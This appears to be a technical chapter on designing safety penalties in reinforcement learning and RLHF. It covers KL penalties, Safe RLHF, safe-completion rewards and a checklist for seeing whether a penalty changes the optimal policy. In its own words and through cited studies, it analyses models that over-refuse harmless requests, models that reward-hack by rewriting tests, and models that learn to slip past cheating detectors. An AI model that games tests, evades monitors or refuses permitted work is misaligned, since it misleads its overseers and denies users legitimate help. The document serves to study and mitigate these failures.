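In the chain, a trained agent that ends in the unsafe state on 80% of its runs may or may not have learned the best policy, depending on the penalty for that state. Suppose each move goes wrong with probability 0.2. An agent that heads for the goal then ends in the unsafe state on 20% of its runs, and one that heads the other way does so on 80%. If the penalty is 3, heading for the goal returns −2.4 and heading the other way returns −2.85, so the trained agent has failed to learn the best policy. If the penalty is 2, the returns are −2.2 and −2.05, so the agent has learned the best policy and the designer needs to change the penalty.

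## Safety terms in language model training

A language model can write too many answers for us to compute its optimal policy exactly, the way we can for the four-state chain. But one of the terms designers usually add to its reward has an optimum that we can write as a single formula.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can describe this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action has only one outcome, because the program just appends the token, and the grade normally depends only on the finished text. We can therefore treat a whole answer as one action. A policy then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

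### How graded answers train a model

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader gives each one a reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe the next step. The program subtracts the average reward of the $G$ answers in the group,

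$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g,$$

then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

For code or mathematics, the grader can be a program that runs tests or checks the result. For open-ended tasks such as counselling, it is often a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training a language model with a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. If $y$ scores 2 points higher than $y'$, this probability is 88%.

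Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, a safety term that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect. If the designer takes 5 points off every answer to questions about poisons, including refusals, training does not change.

Designers commonly add a harmlessness score from a second grader to the reward, along with penalties for breaking particular rules and for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a rule-based penalty for a calculus problem. The correct result scores 1, one known near miss scores 0.6, and other attempts get partial credit for their steps. A model can collect partial credit by repeating early steps, so the grader subtracts 0.3 from the score of a wrong answer that keeps repeating itself,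 though the total can't fall below 0.

This penalty works only if looping adds less than 0.3 to the reward. If repetition raised an attempt's partial credit from 0.1 to 0.5, the attempt would still score 0.2 after the penalty, more than the 0.1 for the shorter version. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping component also gives the policy something new to exploit.

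### The charge for drifting from a reference model

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the trained model's. The charge is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

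To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so they add up to 1.

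Suppose the reference model gives a first answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.2 and a second, with reward 0, with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.2 \times e \approx 0.54$ and 0.8, so the best policy gives the first answer about 40% of the time. Always giving the first answer would receive a reward of 1 but a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first weight grows to about 4,400, and the best policy gives the first answer more than 99.9% of the time.

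Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the first answer. It is designed to move the optimum, and $\beta$ sets how far. The penalty tends to preserve the reference model's behaviour, whether safe or unsafe. If the reference model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time and a safety penalty takes 1 off that answer's reward, the best policy still gives it 3.9% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 times in a million at $\beta = 0.1$. No finite safety penalty brings this rate to zero, so the thresholds above which a failure penalty stops the optimal policy from ever failing don't apply to this objective.

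### When the charge fails to contain a wrong reward

Designers use the KL penalty mainly because a reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it learned from. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when staying close to the reference model is enough. They write the reward as the true quality of an answer plus an error, and show that whether it is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

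Suppose that, with probability $1/t^3$, the reference model produces an answer that the grader overrates by at least $t$. A policy that gives such answers with probability $10/t$ gains about 10 in average reward. For $t = 1{,}000$, one in every 100 of the policy's answers is of this kind, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, one in every 100,000 is, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The gain stays at about 10 while the KL penalty almost disappears, and the policy's answers are on average no better than the reference model's.

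This happens with any heavy-tailed reward, for which the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the probability of an error above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, the same gain of 10 requires a divergence close to 10, however large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

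Kwa and colleagues then tested two fairly small reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one model overrated and found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the base model was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the base model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The test measured rewards rather than errors, and they add that real errors are probably not independent of quality. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

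A grader with a top score of 1 can't make errors of a million, but the KL penalty may still fail to limit the effect of its errors. Suppose working code and a cheat that passes the tests both earn 1, failure earns 0, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference model cheats once in a thousand attempts. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, the best policy cheats about 1% of the time, because it keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. But if the reference model never solves the problem honestly, the best policy cheats 96% of the time.

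Baldo and colleagues saw ordinary reward models fail in training runs whose loss included a KL regulariser. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. In both tasks, the score from the reward model kept rising, while the score on an external benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

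Their remedy, Dynalize, creates new penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of answers with their scores and describes bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then takes 0.5 off an answer for each listed habit it shows. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. The program removes a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it, which keeps the list short but restores the old reward for that habit. The method therefore depends on the second model detecting the habit if it comes back.

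Other researchers have changed the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies it only to the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens, not to its answers. In three tasks, models trained this way cheated less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% under standard training. A sufficiently flexible network could keep its predictions on the prompt unchanged and still cheat in every answer without being penalised, so this term probably works by changing what the model learns, not by making cheating suboptimal. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* reports that a different regulariser towards the reference policy did better than the usual KL penalty. According to Kwa and colleagues, that line of work compares the states that two policies visit instead of the actions they take.

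### When refusing becomes the best answer

A harmlessness score is usually combined with a helpfulness score in a weighted sum, so that harm lowers the reward. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and the grader subtracts $c$ for any answer it flags as harmful. It correctly flags 90% of answers to harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of answers to harmless ones.

| Charge $c$ | Answering a harmless request | Answering a harmful request | Refusing | Best policy |
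|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | Answer both |
| 5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0 | Answer only the harmless request |
| 20 | −1 | −17 | 0 | Refuse both |

Any charge between about 1.1 and 10 gives the intended behaviour. If a designer picks 20 for extra safety, the optimal policy is to refuse everything, even though the model could answer the harmless request. The KL penalty weakens this effect only if $\beta$ is large. If the reference model answers harmless requests 90% of the time, the best policy at a charge of 20 still answers 77% of them with $\beta = 1$, but fewer than one in a thousand with $\beta = 0.1$.

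These figures assume that false alarms are equally likely for all harmless requests. In practice, some harmless requests are more likely to cause them, and the model can read the request before it answers. The best policy then refuses whenever the chance of a flag exceeds $1/c$, which is 5% for a charge of 20. It answers questions about cooking but refuses harmless questions that look like dangerous ones. The range of charges that would let it answer these and still refuse the dangerous ones can be very narrow. If the grader flags 60% of the answers to harmless requests about viruses and 70% of the answers to harmful ones, the charge must be between 1.43 and 1.67.

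Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is common in current models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same work on a benign human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates across all prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. Since a third of the prompts are benign, Kimi K2.6 must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones. The provider's identity predicted refusal, though its home region didn't, and Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse than the others taken together.

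A model can refuse often without being good at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues subtract each model's refusal rate on the benign prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions. It did no better on the sensitive prompts, so the change came mainly from refusing more of the benign ones. The measure counts every refusal of a sensitive prompt as correct, which is debatable because those prompts also describe legitimate research.

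*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests how agents decide whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios are designed to tempt an agent into needless caution, so agents are probably needlessly cautious less often in ordinary work.

We can't tell from either benchmark whether a badly weighted reward caused the refusals. A content filter around the model, which is a kind of shield, can refuse a request that the model's own policy would have answered. On a separate set of prompts that every model should refuse, all of the refusals from Anthropic's models came from such a filter. Companies also rarely publish the weights in their rewards, so outsiders usually can't check them.

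### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained MDP to language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

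The researchers applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new human judgements in each round and, from the second round, added adversarial prompts that had already worked against the model.

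A more direct test compared the first round, which used an adjusted multiplier, with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. Dai and colleagues call the fixed-weight sum "reward shaping" and cite the 1999 paper on potentials, but a fixed penalty for harm is not potential-based and can change which answers are best.

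For the courier, even the correct fixed penalty left several policies tied. Safe RLHF avoids this because it also includes a KL penalty, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes. With that penalty, every weight on the cost has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the weight. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would therefore have the same optimum as the constraint. The seven-weight test shows only that this weight is hard to find by trial and error. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* itself returns to a fixed penalty.

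The limit applies to the average cost, so a very harmless answer, which has a negative cost, can offset a harmful one. This couldn't happen in the courier example, where a broken vase always had a cost of 1 and an intact one 0. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 although one answer in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer, but switched to the average because the stricter version was hard to train. They can tighten the average limit by a margin, but the margin doesn't directly cap the share of harmful answers.

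Several later methods start from Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that addresses the averaging problem more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model.

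Designers can also change how people label refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to images, has annotators give a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness and reserve scores of 2 and 3 for answers that explain the problem and try to reduce the harm. A model trained on these labels gains less from refusing, however the scores are combined.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI changed the formula for the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader gives each answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and another gives a helpfulness score $h$ in the same range. The reward is their product:

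$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$ and receives zero reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, so a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative can receive a fair amount of reward.

With the same grader errors as before, a perfect answer to a harmless request scores 1 on 90% of attempts and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.9. An answer to a harmful request averages 0.1. If a considerate refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.3, the best policy answers the harmless request and refuses the harmful one. A false alarm can reduce an answer's score by at most its helpfulness score, so it can't push the average below zero as the penalty of 20 did.

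But the designer can also no longer increase the penalty. If a bare refusal scores only 0.05 for helpfulness, answering the harmful request becomes optimal, because the grader misses one violation in ten. The scheme therefore works only if good refusals score high for helpfulness or the grader rarely misses a violation.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores still allows greater helpfulness to make up for lower safety. An answer with a mild violation that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would receive a reward of 0.8, more than a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7. Helpfulness cannot compensate for a safety score of 0, because the reward is then 0.

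A test of the method compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the method was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other version's. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a hard refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The training reward scores them similarly.

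Human reviewers who weren't given OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is better evidence that the whole method works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the new version had also trained on example answers that offered partial help before reinforcement learning began.

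The differences between GPT-5 and the older o3 were larger, but those models also differ in many other ways. On prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Charging for cheating in code

A model that learns to program from test results can pass by rewriting the tests. If a detector gives each answer a score $\psi$ between 0 and 1 for signs of cheating, the designer can subtract $\lambda\psi$ from the reward. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and a detector that reads the model's internal states as it writes. The reward for passing the visible tests was 1. The second column of the table gives the reward for a successful cheat with $\psi = 0.9$, and the others give averages from the first 120 training steps.

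| Weight $\lambda$ | Reward for a detected cheat | Share of passes that cheat | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | −8 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

An honest attempt that fails earns a reward of about 0. When the safety term has a weight of 1, a detected cheat still earns slightly more, about 0.1. In a group of seven honest failures and one such cheat, the average reward is 0.0125. The cheat therefore has an advantage of 0.0875, and the update makes cheating more likely even though the detector caught it. At a weight of 2, the same cheat earns much less than an honest failure.

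The result at a weight of 1 also reflects unfinished learning. When Jiang and colleagues continued training at that weight, cheating fell to 0.0% of passes, but with another detector it stayed at 50.9%. Their prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so the high cheating rates without a penalty aren't typical of ordinary use. An honest pass can also be incorrect. Only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

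Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give a similar calculation for a detector that is right 90% of the time. In their task, passing the tests earns 3 and code that compiles earns 0.5. Cheating earns 0.8 on average, which is consistent with a penalty of 3 per detection, since $0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and, after false alarms, earns an average of $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$, which is more than cheating earns.

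On harder problems, cheating may still earn more reward. By the same calculation, its expected reward is higher than that of an honest attempt whenever the model solves a problem less than 20% of the time. This is consistent with the paper's finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating, with or without a detector. A heavier penalty would lower the 20% threshold, but it would also take more reward away from honest solutions that the detector wrongly flags.

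The calculation assumes that the detector's accuracy stays constant during training. Wong and colleagues simulated their detector by flipping correct labels at random, so its errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Real detectors with the same or higher initial accuracy did no better than the simulated ones, and often worse, because the model learned to exploit their systematic mistakes. Jiang and colleagues saw this with a simple text classifier. At a weight of 10, cheating was back to 46% of passing answers by step 240, and the classifier gave nearly all of those cheats a low score. A larger weight can't help at that point, since $\lambda\psi$ stays near zero when $\psi$ does. Similarly, penalising a model's visible reasoning can change that reasoning more than it changes the model's behaviour.

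Cheating can also stop for a while without any penalty. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A designer who checked only the middle of such a run would miss the cheating, although the reward favoured it throughout. Before each update, the paper's method shrinks the advantage of answers that show signs of a shortcut, so that a successful cheat has less influence on the policy.

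## Checking whether the optimum has moved

A designer can check a safety term in seven steps, and the first three need no trained agent. Suppose the courier's designer wants the robot to keep its distance from objects and subtracts $c$ from the reward for every step near one. The short route has 2 such steps, the long route has 5 because it runs beside some shelves, and the bay has none. The short route then returns $7 - 2c$, the long route returns $4 - 5c$, and waiting returns 0.

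The long route scores 3 less than the short one at $c = 0$ and loses a further $3c$ as $c$ increases, so it is never best. The robot drives past the vase when $c$ is below 3.5 and stays in the bay when $c$ is above that.

### Steps 1 and 2: name the target and score it

The designer first writes down the behaviour that the safety term should make optimal, then a few others whose ranking is clear. If the vase is irreplaceable, the ranking might be the long route, then waiting, then the short route. It helps to do this before training, because afterwards the designer may be tempted to accept whatever the agent has learned.

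The second step is to work out each behaviour's return with and without the term, by hand or by running a scripted policy in a simulator. The list should always include waiting, looping and ending the run early, because flawed terms often make one of these optimal. Suppose the robot's sensor also counts the wall of the bay as an object, so that waiting returns $-20c$. If driving into the stairwell ends the run after one step that the term does not penalise, it returns $-1$ and is the best choice when $c > 4$. A designer who compared waiting only with the two routes would miss this and conclude that the robot always delivers.

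Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a comparison into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}.$$

Here $P$ counts the pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y$ counts those that tie only for the person. The score runs from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it as long as all runs start the same way.

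| Safety term | Short route | Long route | Waiting | Best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 0 | Short route | −0.33 |
| Proximity charge of 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Short route | −1 |
| Proximity charge of 4 | −1 | −16 | 0 | Waiting | −0.33 |
| Breakage penalty of 50 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Long route | 0.33 |
| Breakage penalty of 80 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Long route | 1 |

A breakage penalty of 50 has the right optimum but scores only 0.33, because it still ranks the short route above waiting. With ten behaviours, which make 45 pairs, a reward that swaps only the top two scores 0.96 despite having the wrong optimum. The designer should therefore check every pair that includes the target, whatever the overall score.

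Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs when the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% when they had seen only the returns. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

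Hand scoring also shows how two terms interact. With both a proximity charge $c$ and a breakage penalty, the long route beats the short one only when the penalty exceeds $30 + 30c$, and it beats waiting only when $c$ is below 0.8. Adding a charge of 0.5 for extra caution therefore raises the necessary breakage penalty from 30 to 45, and with a charge of 1, waiting beats the long route whatever the breakage penalty. It would be better to apply the charge only to steps near a vase. If the long route has no such steps, it is the best choice whenever $c$ exceeds 1.5.

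The same arithmetic gives the level of risk at which the optimal policy changes. With a breakage penalty of 50, the two routes tie when $7 - 50q = 4$, where $q$ is the short route's chance of breaking the vase. The robot will go back to the short route if someone moves the vase and the risk drops below 6%. Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for nine published driving rewards, comparing a risky drive with staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored higher at a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

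### Step 3: solve a small version exactly

Scoring by hand covers only the behaviours that someone thought of. Value iteration on a small copy of the problem covers all of them, as does the linear programme when there is a limit on cost. Either would find the policy in which the robot collects a bay bonus for 17 steps before delivering. The code should list every optimal action in each state, because at a breakage penalty of exactly 30 both routes are optimal, and code that prints only one might print the safe one.

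It helps to solve the copy with several sets of transition probabilities, because the optimal policy can depend on them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two rewards on a grid of nine squares that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy under one of the rewards changes, and the agent takes a route with a penalty of 1 to stay clear of squares with a penalty of 4.

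A small copy of the environment can't reveal problems in the parts it leaves out. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded an agent in the Atari game *Riverraid* for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting. A designer's own small copy of the game wouldn't have contained the bug.

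### Step 4: sweep the coefficient

Next the designer trains agents with several sizes of the safety term and plots task return and cost separately. For the proximity charge, the plot would show a return of 7 and a breakage rate of 0.1 up to $c = 3.5$, and zero for both beyond that. The long route's return of 4 would never appear.

When a sweep skips the target behaviour like this, there are three likely causes, each needing a different fix. One is that some other behaviour may beat the target on both task reward and the safety term. The short route earns more than the long one and also spends fewer steps near objects, so the term is measuring the wrong thing.

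Alternatively, a mixture of two other behaviours may beat the target. In the building where the long route breaks a vase on 6% of trips, mixing the short route with waiting did slightly better. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that a learner in a small treasure-hunting game, using 11 different weightings, couldn't find the solutions that such mixtures beat. The fix is to add another term or limit, such as one on undelivered parcels.

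Finally, the target may be a mixture, such as taking each route half the time. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when policies may randomise, every point on the best possible trade-off curve is optimal for some weighting. But the target may only tie with other policies under that weighting, so the designer needs a constrained method to select it.

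*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a sweep of this kind on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 25 multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and ten runs for each. On a task where a robot drives in a circle, return fell steeply once the cost dropped below about 20, but allowing more cost above that level increased return only a little. Runs with the same multiplier often differed a great deal.

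Spoor and colleagues plot smoothed averages, which can hide a jump. Near $c = 3.5$, some courier runs would end on the short route and others in the bay, and their average would look like a gentle slope. On the circle task, the multiplier Spoor and colleagues selected for a cost limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75. Plotting every run as its own point is safer.

Their program also rescales the cost at every update to balance it against the reward, so the cost's effective weight changes during training even though the multiplier is fixed. A designer who wants to find the optimum of one particular reward should turn such rescaling off. Sweeps also take a lot of computation. At 23 core-hours per run, each task took about 15 days on a 16-core machine. The hand scores can reduce this computation by showing where to expect a jump.

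*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries multipliers from 0.3 to 1000 and chooses the largest that keeps the task return above 75% of its value without a multiplier. In one task even 0.3 failed, so the range probably started too high. For the courier, this rule would reject every breakage penalty that works, because the long route's return is only 57% of the short route's. It would also accept proximity charges up to 3.5, which change nothing. The return of the intended behaviour, known from step 2, is a better cut-off.

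### Step 5: train without the term and compare behaviour

Total reward is a poor basis for comparing agents trained with and without the safety term. With a proximity penalty of 1, the courier's total falls from 7 to 5, yet the robot behaves exactly as before. A single score can also hide a large change. On tasks with a speed limit, Ji and colleagues found that adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO reduced the safety cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. The designer should instead compare routes, deliveries, breakages, run length and time spent waiting.

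Both agents need enough capacity and training to find their optimum. Pan and colleagues trained a car to join a motorway and rewarded high average speed across all vehicles instead of short journey times. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that traffic on the main road didn't have to slow down, which made the average journey longer. The behaviour changed suddenly, so it was hard to predict from tests with the small networks. Repeating the comparison with a larger network or a longer run makes it less likely that a bad optimum goes unnoticed because the agent was too weak to find it.

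### Step 6: run the policy with the shield on and off

If the system has a shield, the designer should run the same trained policy in a simulator with and without it, and count how often the shield intervenes. If vases break only when the shield is off, the policy still depends on it. If deliveries rise when the shield is off but breakages don't, the shield is blocking safe actions.

A low number of interventions means little by itself, because a robot that never leaves its bay also has none. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar problem with California's figures for self-driving cars, which count how often a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over readily lowers the distance per takeover but may raise the distance per collision, so it helps to look at both distances together.

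### Step 7: measure harm separately

The last step is to measure harm with something that wasn't part of the reward. For the proximity penalty, someone could inspect the vases after each run. At $c = 1$, they would find that the robot still breaks one in ten. At $c = 4$, they would find no damage, but a robot that made no deliveries would also break nothing, so the designer has to count deliveries as well.

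These measurements should continue until training ends, because further optimisation can break the link between a high score and real quality, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. If the designer later adds the separate measure to the reward, it is no longer an independent check.

Measuring rare harm takes many runs. Ruling out a breakage rate of one in ten with 95% confidence takes about 30 runs without a breakage, and ruling out one in a hundred takes about 300.

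### Comparing the reward functions directly

Some measures compare two reward functions without training an agent on either. They have to ignore changes that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, so they first put both rewards into a standard form. Gleave and colleagues introduced one called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which uses

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

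The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from distributions the designer chooses. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the first term falls and $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

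A distance of $D$ limits how much the optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other reward, $R$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is large if the sample rarely includes the transitions that the two optimal policies make. On a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, a uniform sample can give a $K$ of 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound adds nothing unless $D$ is below about 3 in a million.

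Coverage also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when measured on a sample from an expert policy, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on the altered reward had an average return of about −30 under the true reward, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

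Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's transition probabilities as well. In one version, the standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. This is how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once before following $\pi$. Potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both parts, so it has no effect on the difference. The program then scales each standard form to the same size and measures the distance between them.

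The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from using the wrong reward to choose between two policies, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies alike.

For the courier, we can treat the three behaviours as single actions, subtract their average return and scale the results to length 1. The distance between two rewards then ranges from 0 to 2. Adding the useless proximity charge of 1 moves the reward 0.74 from the task reward, while adding the useful breakage penalty of 50 moves it 0.93. So when the optimum has to move, closeness to the task reward is not a reason to prefer a reward. The designer needs to measure distance from a reward that has the intended optimum. The task reward is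 0.93 from the reward with the breakage penalty, and adding the proximity charge to the task reward increases this distance to 1.52.

These measures are most useful for checking a term that is supposed to be harmless shaping. A positive distance doesn't prove that the optimum has moved. For example, the proximity charge of 1 produces a positive distance but leaves the short route optimal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a distance that is zero whenever the optimal policies agree, which is closer to what the designer wants to know, but computing it generally requires knowing those policies.

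For large problems, programs have to estimate the distances from samples. The STARC estimate needs only a simulator and a network that learns $V^\pi$. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of it. The real distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because sampling noise always increases the distance. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.7, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. A designer can include a shaped copy in every comparison to see how large the noise is.

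Other versions deal with limited data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate, and proposes DARD, a measure that uses the environment's transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples with only a few of the possible transitions. On small random problems, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

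If we treat a language model's whole answer as one action, the standard form is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. A program can compute this for many thousands of answers. But a sample from the reference model will contain very few of the rare answers that a trained model might exploit, so two rewards can look almost identical on the sample and still have very different optima.

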